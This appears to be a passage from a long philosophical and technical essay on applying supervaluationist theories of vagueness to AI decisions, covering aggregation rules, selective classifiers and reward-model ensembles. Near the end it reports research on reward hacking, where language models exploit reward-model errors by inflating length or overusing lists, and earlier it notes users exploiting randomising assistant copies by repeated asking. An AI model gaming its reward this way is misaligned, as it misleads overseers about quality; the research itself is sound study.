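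Separate copies of a system create the opposite problem. Williams uses duplicates of Alpha to explain Randomize, and his theory isn't affected if they choose differently, but such differences matter a great deal for software that runs in thousands of conversations at once. Suppose each copy of the public body's assistant has its own score. If one copy gets a request for b, it withholds b with a chance of one third. If another gets a request for c, it releases c with a chance of one third. So one time in nine, the body withholds the less sensitive document and releases the more sensitive one. No precisification permits that combination, and a single copy would never produce it.

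People can also exploit the differences between copies. Each new copy has a one in three chance of releasing c, so someone who puts the same request to ten copies has a 98 per cent chance of getting c from at least one. When a release cannot be undone, letting copies randomise separately is close to a policy of granting the request to anyone who keeps asking.

The copies could share one score, so that the first decision about c binds them all. They would then treat people alike, and asking again would be useless. But a single arbitrary choice would affect everyone, including people in cases the designers never considered, and if the choice was bad, there would be no copies that decided differently to reveal it. So it makes sense to ask a human about the first case of each kind, even when the case seems too trivial to justify the delay. The copies can then reuse that answer when there is no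 time to ask.

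## Unanimity compared with majority and averaging

Two of the three admissible precisifications make document c confidential, but a unanimity rule requires all three. An agent following that rule could not accept even a claim that was true on ninety-nine of a hundred admissible precisifications. It could instead accept whatever is true on most precisifications, or weight each precisification and average the scores.

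### Putting it to a vote

Majority voting works when the assistant applies it only to the five documents. Two of the three precisifications make b releasable and two make c confidential, so the assistant releases a and b and withholds the rest, as p₂ requires. Problems arise when the assistant also applies majority voting to the claims that link one document to the next.

| Claim | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | Majority |
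|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is releasable | true | true | true | true |
| If a is releasable, so is b | false | true | true | true |
| If b is releasable, so is c | true | false | true | true |
| If c is releasable, so is d | true | true | false | true |
| d is confidential | true | true | true | true |

The first four claims entail that d is releasable, which contradicts the fifth. An assistant that accepted them all could reason its way to leaking d, as in the sorites.

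A higher threshold short of unanimity may not help. Suppose there are 101 documents, the first clearly releasable and the last clearly confidential, and 100 precisifications that each draw the line in a different place. Each step along the series claims that if one document is releasable, so is the next, and each of these claims fails on exactly one precisification. A rule that accepted any claim true on 99 per cent of precisifications would accept every step, which would lead to the conclusion that the last document is releasable. This is at least one good reason to let a single precisification block a verdict.

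List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, give a smaller example with two unconnected claims. Suppose a clinic's assistant may share a record if the patient consented and the request is urgent, and suppose there are three precisifications of these words:

| | The patient consented | The request is urgent | The patient consented and the request is urgent |
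|---|---|---|---|
| **Precisification 1** | true | true | true |
| **Precisification 2** | true | false | false |
| **Precisification 3** | false | true | false |
| **Majority** | true | true | false |
| **Unanimity** | indeterminate | indeterminate | indeterminate |

A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects their conjunction. The assistant will therefore share the record if it applies majority rule to the conditions separately, but not if it applies it to the conclusion.

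### Five conditions and one rule

List and colleagues borrow their method from the theory of judgment aggregation, which studies how a court or a panel can combine its members' yes-or-no answers to connected questions. Precisifications take the place of the members. Each one gives a complete and consistent set of answers, and a rule turns these into a single overall set. The rule should meet five conditions:

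1. It gives a result for every combination of answers that the precisifications could supply.
2. If it accepts some claims, it accepts whatever follows from them in classical logic.
3. If the precisifications agree about every claim, it adopts their answers.
4. Whether it accepts a claim depends only on which precisifications make that claim true.
5. Each precisification makes a difference to the result in at least one possible situation.

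They prove that only supervaluationism meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second, as both tables show. Always following p₂ fails the fifth, because p₁ and p₃ then never matter.

The proof shows where the veto comes from. By the fourth condition, the rule needs to know only which precisifications make a claim true. Call a set of precisifications a winning coalition for a claim if the rule accepts the claim when it is true on exactly those precisifications. List and colleagues first show that the same coalitions must win for every claim, since otherwise the rule would sometimes accept a claim without accepting its consequences. They then show that the winning coalitions form what mathematicians call a filter:

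- The set of all the precisifications wins, and the empty set does not.
- Adding precisifications to a winning coalition produces another winning coalition.
- The precisifications that two winning coalitions have in common also form a winning coalition.

The last property is the most restrictive. Suppose that in the clinic any two precisifications win. Precisifications 1 and 2 make it true that the patient consented, and 1 and 3 make it true that the request is urgent, so the rule accepts both claims. By the second condition, it must also accept their conjunction. But the conjunction is true only on precisification 1, so precisification 1 must win on its own. Precisifications 2 and 3 also win together, and that set doesn't overlap with the set containing only precisification 1, so the empty set would have to win too, which is impossible.

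With finitely many precisifications, the overlap of all the winning coalitions is itself a winning coalition, and the smallest one. The rule accepts a claim exactly when it is true on every precisification in this smallest coalition. Each of these precisifications therefore has a veto, and the others have no influence. The fifth condition puts every precisification in the coalition, which gives unanimity. The theorem takes the list of precisifications as given, so it can't be used to decide which ones should have a veto.

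If the rule must also accept either the claim or its negation in every case, the first four conditions shrink the group to a single precisification. List and colleagues point out that this is the structure of epistemicism, the view that one boundary is correct even if nobody knows which. The result also has the same mathematical basis as Kenneth Arrow's theorem that any voting system for three or more options that meets a few mild-looking conditions makes one voter a dictator.

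Another variant replaces the second condition with its mirror image for claims that the rule does not accept. Subvaluationism is then the only rule left. It counts a claim as true if it is true on at least one precisification. In the nineteenth century, a New York inspector of fish oil sued to collect $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil. If some admissible precisifications of "fish" include whales and others don't, subvaluationism counts both "whale oil is fish oil" and "whale oil is not fish oil" as true. The court had to choose between them, and it found for the inspector.

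The fifth condition is a modest assumption when there are only three precisifications. A real word may have infinitely many, since a line on a continuous scale can fall anywhere. The theorem still holds in that case, but it relies more heavily on the fifth condition. The rule "accept whatever is true on all but finitely many precisifications" meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth, because changing one precisification never changes the result. Anyone who doubts that a single precisification out of infinitely many should be able to block a verdict won't count this as a fault in the rule, and can object that the theorem assumes part of what it was supposed to prove.

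### Ways around the theorem

A supermajority rule never accepts an inconsistent set of claims if its threshold is high enough, and how high depends on the claims under consideration. An inconsistent set is minimal if removing any one claim leaves a consistent set. For example, "the patient consented", "the request is urgent" and "it is not the case that both hold" form a minimal inconsistent set of three. Let k be the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set among the claims under consideration. If the rule accepts only claims that are true on more than (k − 1)/k of the precisifications, the accepted claims are always consistent.

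In the clinic k is 3, so a claim is accepted only if more than two thirds of the precisifications support it. Each accepted claim then fails on fewer than a third of them, so the failures of three accepted claims can't cover every precisification. At least one precisification therefore makes all three claims true. Since no precisification makes an inconsistent set true, the three claims must be consistent.

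The threshold rises quickly as more claims are logically linked. A condition with ten parts makes k at least 11, so the rule requires more than 10/11, about 91 per cent. The sorites with 101 documents has 100 steps plus a claim at each end, which makes k at least 102 and the threshold about 99.02 per cent, just above the 99 per cent that failed. If there are a hundred precisifications, the rule then requires unanimity.

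A supermajority rule also leaves awkward gaps. Suppose there are a hundred precisifications, the threshold is 67, and each of the clinic's two conditions holds on 70. The two may hold together on as few as 40. The assistant would then accept that the patient consented and that the request is urgent, but would neither accept nor reject that both are true.

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, show that no shared threshold below unanimity avoids this once k is more than 2. If there are n precisifications and the threshold is m, an accepted claim can fail on as many as n − m of them. Two accepted claims can fail on different precisifications, so their conjunction can fail on as many as 2(n − m). The conjunction is sure to meet the threshold only if 2(n − m) ≤ n − m, which requires m = n.

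The thresholds needn't all be the same. Legislatures often require more votes for a constitutional amendment than for an ordinary law, and a clinic could require more precisifications for consent than for urgency. With a hundred precisifications, the three thresholds rule out the contradiction in the table as long as they add up to more than 200. Requiring 90 for "the patient consented", 60 for "the request is urgent" and 51 for "not both" would be enough. The earlier rule of releasing only what is definitely not confidential also sets unequal thresholds, since one precisification is enough to withhold a document but releasing it takes all of them.

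Other rules drop the fourth condition and let the answer to one question depend on the answers to others. The assistant could vote on each of the two conditions and deduce the conclusion from the results, in which case it shares the record. Strong Kleene logic works similarly, since it applies the unanimity test only to simple sentences.

The assistant could also take the questions in some order and let earlier answers limit later ones. If it first finds that the two conditions don't both hold, and then that the patient consented, it has to conclude that the request is not urgent, though the request is urgent on two of the three precisifications. If it instead starts by asking about each condition separately, it reaches the opposite decision. Dietrich and List warn that whoever sets the order can manipulate the result, and here that may be the person asking for the record.

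The assistant could instead choose the consistent set of answers with the fewest disagreements with the precisifications. In the clinic case this produces a three-way tie, because each precisification's answers to the three claims in the table have a total of four disagreements with those of the other two.

### Cut-offs on a single scale

Under the first condition, the rule must handle every possible combination of answers, including some that will never arise. On a single scale of sensitivity, for instance, no precisification makes b confidential and c releasable. List and colleagues show that majority voting is consistent if we can line up the precisifications so that, for every claim, those that make it true are all at one end. With an odd number of precisifications, any claim that is true on most of them is then true on the middle one. The majority's answers are therefore the middle precisification's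 answers, which must be consistent.

"b is confidential" and "c is confidential" both fit this pattern, since the first is true on p₁ alone and the second on p₁ and p₂. "If b is releasable, so is c" does not fit, because it fails on p₂ but holds on the precisifications on either side of it. This is why the majority verdicts in the first table contradict one another. An assistant can avoid the contradiction by taking votes only on whether each document is confidential and deriving everything else by logic, which gives the same verdicts as p₂.

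A theorem also supports majority voting. In *Majority voting on restricted domains*, Dietrich and List (2010) prove that, for a wide range of restricted domains, majority voting is the only rule that can treat all voters alike, treat accepting and rejecting a claim alike, and never produce a contradiction. Unanimity fails the second requirement, since a claim that is true on half of the precisifications fails the test, and so does its negation.

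So the case for unanimity is weakest for one word on one scale, the kind of example that philosophers of vagueness use most. The company has no logical reason to prefer a unanimity rule to the middle line. If it wants b withheld, it has to be because leaks are worse than delays. It would then not want a rule that treats accepting and rejecting alike, so it can turn down majority voting without disputing the theorem.

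The case is stronger when there is a second scale. List and colleagues call their condition very demanding and don't expect it to hold where several vague words are involved. The result of a majority vote also depends on how we count precisifications. Suppose p₁ leaves open an unrelated detail, such as whether a list of staff birthdays is confidential, and there are five ways to settle it, depending on how much the list includes. If p₂ and p₃ each settle it in only one way, p₁ now has five votes out of seven, and the majority makes b confidential although nobody has learned anything about b. A unanimity rule gives the same verdict on b however many versions of p₁ we count.

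### From truth to action

These theorems are about which claims to accept, but an agent that accepts neither "I may share the record" nor its negation still has to either share the record or keep it.

Once a default action fills the gap, the agent answers every question, so the theorem about dictators applies. Any rule that answers every question one at a time, respects unanimity and doesn't just follow a single precisification will contradict itself in some situation. The assistant that withheld both the commercial plans and the staff birthdays was an example, since no precisification made both confidential. Such a contradiction may be acceptable in a policy for action, though not in a theory of truth.

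The five conditions also leave out how much is at stake. Piggins and Salles discuss an example of Sen's in which a planner compares two states of society. One person is much better off in the first, and another is slightly better off in the second. The two people disagree about which is better, but the planner can reasonably rank the first higher. Precisifications can differ in the same way. Suppose one project would help 50 needy families on p₁ and 7 on p₂, and another would help 8 on each. Neither is better on both precisifications, and a vote would be tied, but few councils would hesitate to choose the first project.

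### Averaging the scores

Averaging takes into account how well each option scores on each precisification. The agent gives each precisification a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For each option, it multiplies the score on each precisification by that precisification's weight and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the highest total.

Averaging never selects the compromise C in the grant example, because C scores 4 and either A or B scores at least 5 on any mixture of p₁ and p₂. If C helped six families, it would win for any weight on p₁ between 0.4 and 0.6, and if it helped nine, for any weight between 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging therefore rejects a poor compromise but can choose a good one, which Caprice would forbid.

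A commitment to unanimity can lead to averaging. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) builds on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each member of a society ranks gambles by expected utility, that a planner does too, and that the planner adopts any preference that everyone shares. Then the planner's utilities must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, though the theorem doesn't specify the weights. If we replace people with precisifications, an agent that respects every unanimous comparison and ranks all gambles by expected score has to average. An agent that follows pairwise unanimity avoids averaging only because it leaves some options unranked.

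An epistemicist can treat each precisification's weight as the probability that it is the correct one, but a supervaluationist needs another source for the weights. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, suggest that precisifications can be admissible to different degrees, depending on how well they fit the word's existing meaning. The value of a claim is the total weight of the precisifications on which it is true.

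These values obey the laws of probability, so they preserve penumbral connections. Like the earlier scores for documents b and c, they also distinguish borderline cases that plain supervaluationism treats alike.

On this account, the conclusion of a valid argument can fall short of full value by at most the sum of its premises' shortfalls. With equal weights, the three doubtful steps in the first table each fall short by a third, for a total of 1, so the conclusion that d is releasable can have a value of 0, as it does. This explains how each step in a long sorites can be almost perfectly true and the conclusion wholly false. An agent using these values should therefore carry them through its reasoning. If it rounds each step up to "true", it is again using the supermajority rule, which led to the leak of the documents.

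Under averaging, whether one dissenting precisification blocks a verdict depends on its weight and on the stakes. Suppose leaking a confidential document does 10 units of harm and withholding a releasable one does 1. If the precisifications that make a document confidential have a total weight of w, releasing it has an average harm of 10w, and withholding it has an average harm of 1 − w. The assistant should release it only if w is below 1/11. If a leak does 1,000 units of harm, w must be below 1/1,001. As leaks become more harmful, averaging gets closer to a unanimity rule, because even a precisification with very little weight will block release if the stakes are high enough.

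This calculation treats w like the chance of a mistake, which suits epistemicists, but it is less clear why a supervaluationist should treat it that way. If it is indeterminate whether c is confidential, there is no unknown fact for the agent to gamble on when releasing c. Iacona and Iaquinto also read their values as the degree to which one should accept a claim. This second reading fits almost any theory of vagueness, but it doesn't determine how bad a borderline leak is compared with a clear one. They also concede that their weights are more precise than the meanings they represent. Nobody could say whether p₁ should get 0.30 or 0.35. An agent could use a range of weights and act only on what the whole range supports, but that is another unanimity rule, applied to weightings instead of precisifications.

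Averaging also needs a common scale. In the grant example, both precisifications count families. Suppose p₂ counted people instead, and each family had four members. B would then score 40 on p₂ and C would score 16. With equal weights, C would beat A by 10 to 5 instead of losing by 5 to 4. This change of scale doesn't alter the order of the projects on either precisification, so it doesn't affect unanimity or majority voting, which use only that order.

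One remedy is to rescale each precisification's scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. The ranking of two options can then depend on which other options are available. On the original figures with equal weights, A scores 0.5 and C scores 0.4. Adding a fifth project that would help 20 needy families on p₁ and none on p₂ lowers A to 0.25 and C to 0.3, so the council would now prefer C to A even though neither project has changed.

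### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. When people disagree about both facts and values, they can all support the same act for conflicting reasons. Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997 and published in 2015.

Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions and a fast-growing, westernised neighbour across the river. An international organisation will build a bridge if the people of the poor country want one, and they all do. Some hope and expect that the bridge will sweep away the old way of life, while the rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience.

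Suppose that not building the bridge is worth 0 to everyone and that building it has these values:

| | Value if the old life disappears | Value if it survives | Chance that it disappears | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderniser** | +10 | −10 | 90% | +8 |
| **Traditionalist** | −10 | +10 | 10% | +8 |
| **Moderniser with the traditionalist's belief** | +10 | −10 | 10% | −8 |
| **Traditionalist with the moderniser's belief** | −10 | +10 | 90% | −8 |

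Both expect +8, and if they swapped beliefs, both would expect −8. If the bridge also costs each person 1, each still expects +7. But whatever happens, one will end up with +9 and the other with −11, a combined loss of 2. So they unanimously support a project that is certain to do more harm than good, at least if we count them equally.

Mongin argues that the organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to build, because a shared preference matters only because of the reasons behind it, and here the groups' reasons conflict. The organisation may still build, but only by siding with one of the groups. In a similar example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds rule because each side believes that more than two thirds of voters agree with it, which can't be true of both.

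Supertruth usually doesn't have the same fault, although it also counts agreement regardless of the reasons behind it. A family in project C is needy on p₁ because its income is low and on p₂ because its housing is bad. These reasons are different, but both are true. The moderniser's and the traditionalist's reasons, by contrast, include incompatible predictions, at least one of which is badly wrong. Precisifications of a word like "needy" differ about what the word covers but share the same facts, so they can't produce agreement that rests on incompatible predictions. Such agreement can arise when an agent consults several people or models that each have their own beliefs as well as their own values.

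Designers can check for it by recombining the beliefs and values. If nothing ties the moderniser's belief to the moderniser's values, the combinations in the last two rows of the table are as reasonable as those in the first two. When all four are included, the bridge no longer has unanimous support.

The same check applies to Mongin's second version of the story, in which nobody is uncertain. Everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics welcome the first effect and regret the second, and the sentimentalists do the reverse. Suppose each group gives +5 to the effect it likes and −2 to the other, for a total of +3. Mongin thinks this agreement is spurious too. But any average of the two groups' scores is also +3, so the argument from a certain loss no longer applies. The question is whether someone could reasonably dislike both effects.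 That person would score the bridge at −4, and support for it would no longer be unanimous. If these scorings were precisifications of "benefit", a penumbral connection might rule out disliking both effects, and then the agreement would stand.

A shared refusal to judge can also mislead. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians, Ann and Bob, who are considering a reform. In one state of the world the reform is worth +30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other these values are reversed. Both put the chance of the first state between 20 and 80 per cent. At 80 per cent Ann expects +10, and at 20 per cent Bob does, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good. Society still has reason to say so, because the reform makes the two of them worse off by 40 in total in either state. Kurata and Nakamura prove that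 a society that always respects such shared reservations must, in most cases, ignore everyone's values but one person's. They recommend respecting them only when people value the outcomes in question in the same way.

Mongin considers a similar restriction on ordinary agreement, counting it only when people agree in both their probabilities and their values. Even then, agreement can still mislead. Suppose an urn contains 10 per cent white balls and 90 per cent black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew white will say odd, because the other ball was probably black, and someone who drew black will say even for the same reason. If both say odd, both must have drawn white, so the observer should be certain that the number is two, which is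 even. Averaging their probabilities would not help, because both give "even" a probability of 10 per cent and the average is therefore also 10 per cent.

*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) notes that an average that multiplies probabilities instead of adding them avoids such errors. In the urn example, we would apply it to each complete outcome, such as "the first ball was white and the second black". The second person knows that this outcome did not happen and gives it a probability of 0, so the product is 0 whatever the first person thinks. Either person can rule out an outcome in this way, and the only outcome that neither rules out is two white balls.

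The two people could also tell each other their first answers. Each could then work out that the other drew white, and both would change their answer to "even". An agent that relies on several sources should therefore let them share what they know before it treats their agreement as conclusive.

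## Machine learning systems that act only when all candidates agree

Many rules usually fit all of a learning system's training examples, and the system normally picks one. It could instead keep them all and answer only when they agree. Computer scientists have built such systems, proved guarantees about them and measured how often they decline to answer.

### Declining when the surviving rules disagree

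Suppose the company scores its documents for sensitivity from 0 to 100. This time there is an exact line above which documents are confidential, but the assistant doesn't know where it is. The assistant sees two labelled examples, a releasable document that scores 30 and a confidential one that scores 70. Any line between 30 and 70 fits both examples. All these lines agree about documents that score 30 or below and 70 or above, so the assistant can safely classify those and should decline the rest. If it then learns that a document scoring 50 is releasable, it only has to decline documents that score between 50 and 70.

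*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies this strategy in general. A selective classifier may decline to classify an item. Its coverage is the share of items it classifies, and its risk is its error rate on those items. The learner starts with a class of candidate rules and discards every rule that gets a training example wrong. It then classifies a new item only if all the surviving rules give it the same label.

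If the class initially included the correct rule, this learner never makes a mistake. The correct rule gets every training example right, so it survives, and any label that all the survivors give must be correct. No other strategy that guarantees no errors can classify more items, because when two survivors disagree about an item, either could be the correct rule, and any label might therefore be wrong.

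Coverage depends on the number of examples. For a class of N rules and m randomly drawn examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, coverage is at least

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 100 rules, 1,000 examples and δ set at 5 per cent, the learner classifies at least 92.8 per cent of items. An ordinary learner, which picks any surviving rule and classifies everything, has a matching guarantee that its error rate is below 0.8 per cent. Both figures are worst cases, but they suggest that the cautious learner may decline about 7 per cent of items to avoid errors on less than 1 per cent.

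The learner can decline much more often when there are infinitely many candidate rules. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe items that lie on two arcs bulging towards each other, where the candidate rules are straight lines that pass between the arcs. The lines that fit the examples seen so far agree only inside polygons whose corners lie on the arcs. The rest of each arc lies outside the polygons, so the learner declines practically every new item, however many examples it has seen. Results are much better on more favourable data, and for straight-line rules the learner can quickly test whether the candidates agree. It adds the new item to its examples, first with one label and then with the other, and declines if some line fits the examples both times.

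A system can decline much less often if its designers can tolerate a few errors. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let the user set a target error rate, then look for the largest share of cases the network can answer while meeting it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the network accepted almost 60 per cent of the images, and they could guarantee with 99.9 per cent probability that its top five guesses included the right label for at least 98 per cent of those.

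### The area of Ohio

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies the same idea to language. (Rinard here is the computer scientist Martin Rinard, not Susanna Rinard.) The system turns a question into a database query or outputs "don't know". It learns from examples that pair whole questions with whole queries but don't mark which word contributes which part.

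A mapping assigns each word a collection of query terms, which may be empty. To translate a phrase, the system pools the terms of its words. A mapping is consistent if it gives the right output for every training example, and an input is safe if all consistent mappings give it the same output. Suppose the training examples are:

- "cities in Iowa" → city, IA
- "cities in Ohio" → city, OH
- "area of Iowa" → area, IA

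"Iowa" has to supply IA, because IA appears in both outputs for Iowa and not in the output for Ohio. Likewise, "Ohio" supplies OH. But the examples don't show whether "cities" or "in" supplies the term city, or whether "area" or "of" supplies the term area. That leaves four consistent mappings, which can be tried on three new phrases:

| City comes from | Area comes from | "area of Ohio" | "area Ohio" | "cities of Ohio" |
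|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cities" | "area" | area, OH | area, OH | city, OH |
| "cities" | "of" | area, OH | OH | city, area, OH |
| "in" | "area" | area, OH | area, OH | OH |
| "in" | "of" | area, OH | OH | area, OH |

"Area of Ohio" is safe, although the system can't determine what "area" or "of" means separately. It could get the same output from the examples by subtracting "cities in Iowa" from "cities in Ohio" and adding "area of Iowa". The other two phrases are not safe, so the system answers "don't know". As with "pink or red", the whole can be settled even when its parts are not, and a system that required agreement on each word would have answered "don't know" to all three phrases.

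The same proof as before shows that the system never answers wrongly, because the true mapping is always among the consistent ones. Its precision, the share of its answers that are correct, is therefore 100 per cent. Recall is the share of all the right answers that the system gives.

Real vocabularies have too many consistent mappings to check one by one. Khani and colleagues allow a word to supply a fraction of a term, which makes the consistent mappings a continuous region. They take one mapping from inside the region and choose a second at random from a small ball around it. If these two give a phrase the same output, with probability 1 all the other consistent mappings do too.

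For example, the first mapping might get half of the term area from "area" and half from "of", and the second might get 0.53 from "area" and 0.47 from "of". Both supply exactly one area for "area of Ohio". For "area Ohio" they supply 0.5 and 0.53, so the system outputs "don't know". The mappings that agree with the first one on an unsafe phrase form such a thin slice of the region that a randomly chosen second mapping has no chance of falling in it. Comparing two mappings from the table would not be enough, because the first and third happen to agree on "area Ohio". Allowing fractions adds candidates, which can only reduce the number of safe phrases, so precision stays at 100 per cent.

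Khani and colleagues tested the system on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about American geography, such as "what river runs through the most states". They used 600 for training and 280 for testing. The system's precision was 100 per cent. It recovered 70 per cent of the query terms, and the complete query for 59 per cent of the questions. The best existing system, which used more hand-tuning, had precision and recall of 91.1 per cent. Of the 280 test questions, the cautious system answered about 165 correctly and none wrongly, while the existing system answered about 255 correctly and about 25 wrongly. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Khani and colleagues suggest using their system as a first filter in critical applications and having people answer the questions it refuses.

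### When the truth is not on the list

Both proofs assume that the correct rule is among the candidates, which was not strictly true for the GeoQuery dataset. There, "largest" means biggest in "largest city" but longest in "largest river", so no mapping that gives each word one fixed output can get both right. Khani and colleagues handled this case by using pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. They say that their assumptions still did not hold for the real data, so the theorem did not guarantee the perfect score. Even with no errors in about 165 answers, the true error rate could still be nearly 2 per cent.

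The guarantee fails when every candidate makes the same mistake. Suppose a system that works with single words has seen "city", "river" and "largest city", but never "largest river". Every mapping consistent with these examples then makes "largest" mean "biggest". The candidates all agree on the wrong query for "largest river", and the user can't tell from their agreement that it is wrong.

A larger class of candidates is less likely to leave out the correct one, but it also leads to more refusals. If a word could mean anything in a new context, the system would never answer a new question. Khani and colleagues also handle mistakes in the training data by keeping more candidates. If up to k labels may be wrong, the system keeps every mapping that disagrees with at most k examples. In their tests on artificial data, precision stayed at 100 per cent as k rose, but recall fell. Wiener and El-Yaniv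 (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, show that a learner can do without the assumption that the class contains a correct candidate. By declining some items, it can match the best rule in the class on the rest, including any mistakes that rule makes.

### When no candidate is the correct one

The proofs of these guarantees require that a correct candidate remain in the set. Epistemicists can use the guarantees unchanged by treating the hidden boundary as the correct rule, but supervaluationists can't, because they hold that no precisification is uniquely correct.

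A substitute is available if the agent's list contains every admissible precisification, because whatever they all agree on is then supertrue. But this is just the definition of supertruth, and it requires a much more complete list. If the confidential documents really are the ones that p₂ picks out, the list only has to include p₂. Leaving out p₁ by mistake does no harm, and even lets the assistant correctly classify document b as releasable. But if p₁, p₂ and p₃ are all admissible and none is uniquely correct, omitting any of them can make the assistant treat a borderline case as clear. Without p₁, for example, it wrongly reports that b is clearly releasable.

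The assistant's refusals also differ from those of El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner, which refuses less often as it sees more examples. With finitely many rules, the learner's coverage approaches 100 per cent. Examples of how people use a vague word will never settle b and c, so the assistant's coverage should stay at three of the five documents however many examples it is trained on. Designers who treated the two refusals as a fault and trained them away would have given the word a boundary without noticing.

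Ordinary labelled data can have this effect. If an annotator has to label every document and marks b as confidential, a learner that discards every rule that conflicts with a label will keep only p₁. If a second annotator marks c as releasable, no candidate fits both labels. Khani's method for noisy data would treat one of the labels as a mistake, although neither annotator misused the word. Letting annotators answer "borderline" would avoid this, as long as the learner didn't use those answers to eliminate candidates.

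### Reading a reward function cautiously

The systems described so far can decline with little harm, but a robot in the middle of a field has to do something. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way for such an agent to act cautiously. A reward function scores each thing an agent might do. A designer writes one with certain environments in mind, and its scores may be wrong in others. Hadfield-Menell's agent therefore treats the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants.

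The agent infers which true reward functions would have made the written one a sensible choice for the environments where the designer tested it. A possible true function is more probable if the behaviour produced by the written function scores well on it in those environments. If several possible functions would have led to the same behaviour there, the agent can't distinguish them from the written function alone, so it keeps them all.

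The paper's main example is a robot that crosses a landscape of grass and dirt paths. The designer tested it where there was no lava and forgot that lava exists, so the written reward function tells the agent nothing about lava. Suppose each square of dirt costs 1 point, and the robot can cross four squares of dirt and two of lava or go around on ten squares of dirt. The agent might consider three values for a square of lava:

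| | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth −20 | Lava worth +5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Across the lava** | −4 | −44 | +6 | −44 |
| **Around the lava** | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

An agent that took the written reward literally, with lava worth 0, would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell's agent chooses the plan with the best worst case, so it goes around. In the paper's simulations, the literal agents often went through the lava, while the worst-case planners mostly avoided it.

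Crossing is better than the detour on two of the three candidates, so the detour is not best on every candidate. But the worst-case rule is related to unanimity, because a plan's worst case is at least −10 only if every candidate gives it at least −10. The rule also never chooses a plan when another is better on every candidate. Unlike the proofs about selective classifiers, it makes sense even if no candidate is uniquely correct. The designer would presumably have had an answer about lava if asked. If her reward function penalised "damage" and the robot met a borderline case, she might have no answer, but the robot could still apply the rule to the precisifications of "damage".

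The drawback is that the agent avoids anything unfamiliar, even if it is harmless or useful. If the strange squares were newly laid road, it would still take the detour. Its caution depends on how bad the worst candidate is. If the candidate values for lava ran only from −2 to +5, the worst case for crossing would be −8 and the agent would cross. If there were no limit on how bad unfamiliar things could be, the agent would avoid them all whenever it could.

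### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models usually train a reward model instead of writing a reward function by hand. They ask people which of two responses is better, and the reward model, a second network, learns to predict those preferences. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Past a certain point, the language model often raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of improving its responses, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation.

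One defence is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. Developers can use the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Using the lowest score is closest to a unanimity rule, because a response then scores well only if every model scores it well.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the three rules. A large reward model stood in for human judges and labelled the training data. Five much smaller reward models learned from those labels, each with a different random seed. In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and the ensemble chose the best. Coste and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a quarter of the labels reversed, to imitate disagreement among real annotators.

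Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation in this test when they used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. Using the average led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, all three rules improved final response quality by about 30 per cent over a single reward model, and with noisy labels by up to about 75 per cent. When the researchers trained the language model against the ensemble, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only with a small added penalty for diverging from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality. The researchers warn that taking the lowest score can also lower quality because it is so cautious.

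Their argument for using the lowest score has the same form as the earlier proofs. If at least one member of the ensemble doesn't overrate a response, the ensemble doesn't either. The method is therefore vulnerable to errors that all the members share.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several such errors. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. The 25 largest reward models for summaries were about equally accurate on familiar data, averaging 71.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two built on different starting models each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. With the average rule, summaries chosen by an ensemble built on different starting models beat those of the untuned system 90 per cent of the time, compared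 with 87.3 per cent for an ensemble built on one starting model and 85.3 per cent for a single reward model. Using the lowest score as the ensemble's score was generally worse than the other rules.

Language models trained against the most diverse ensembles of reward models still picked up bad habits that every member rewarded. About half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the responses in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training pushes responses far from the reward models' training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A unanimity rule does not block these responses, because every reward model favours them.

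Using the lowest score also requires a common scale. A reward model is trained only on which response is better, so adding a constant to all its scores for a prompt doesn't change its predictions. If one member scores every response 3 points lower than the others do, the lowest score will usually be that member's, and the other members will rarely affect the result. Eisenstein and colleagues had to change the training to prevent these arbitrary shifts.

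### From the average to the worst case

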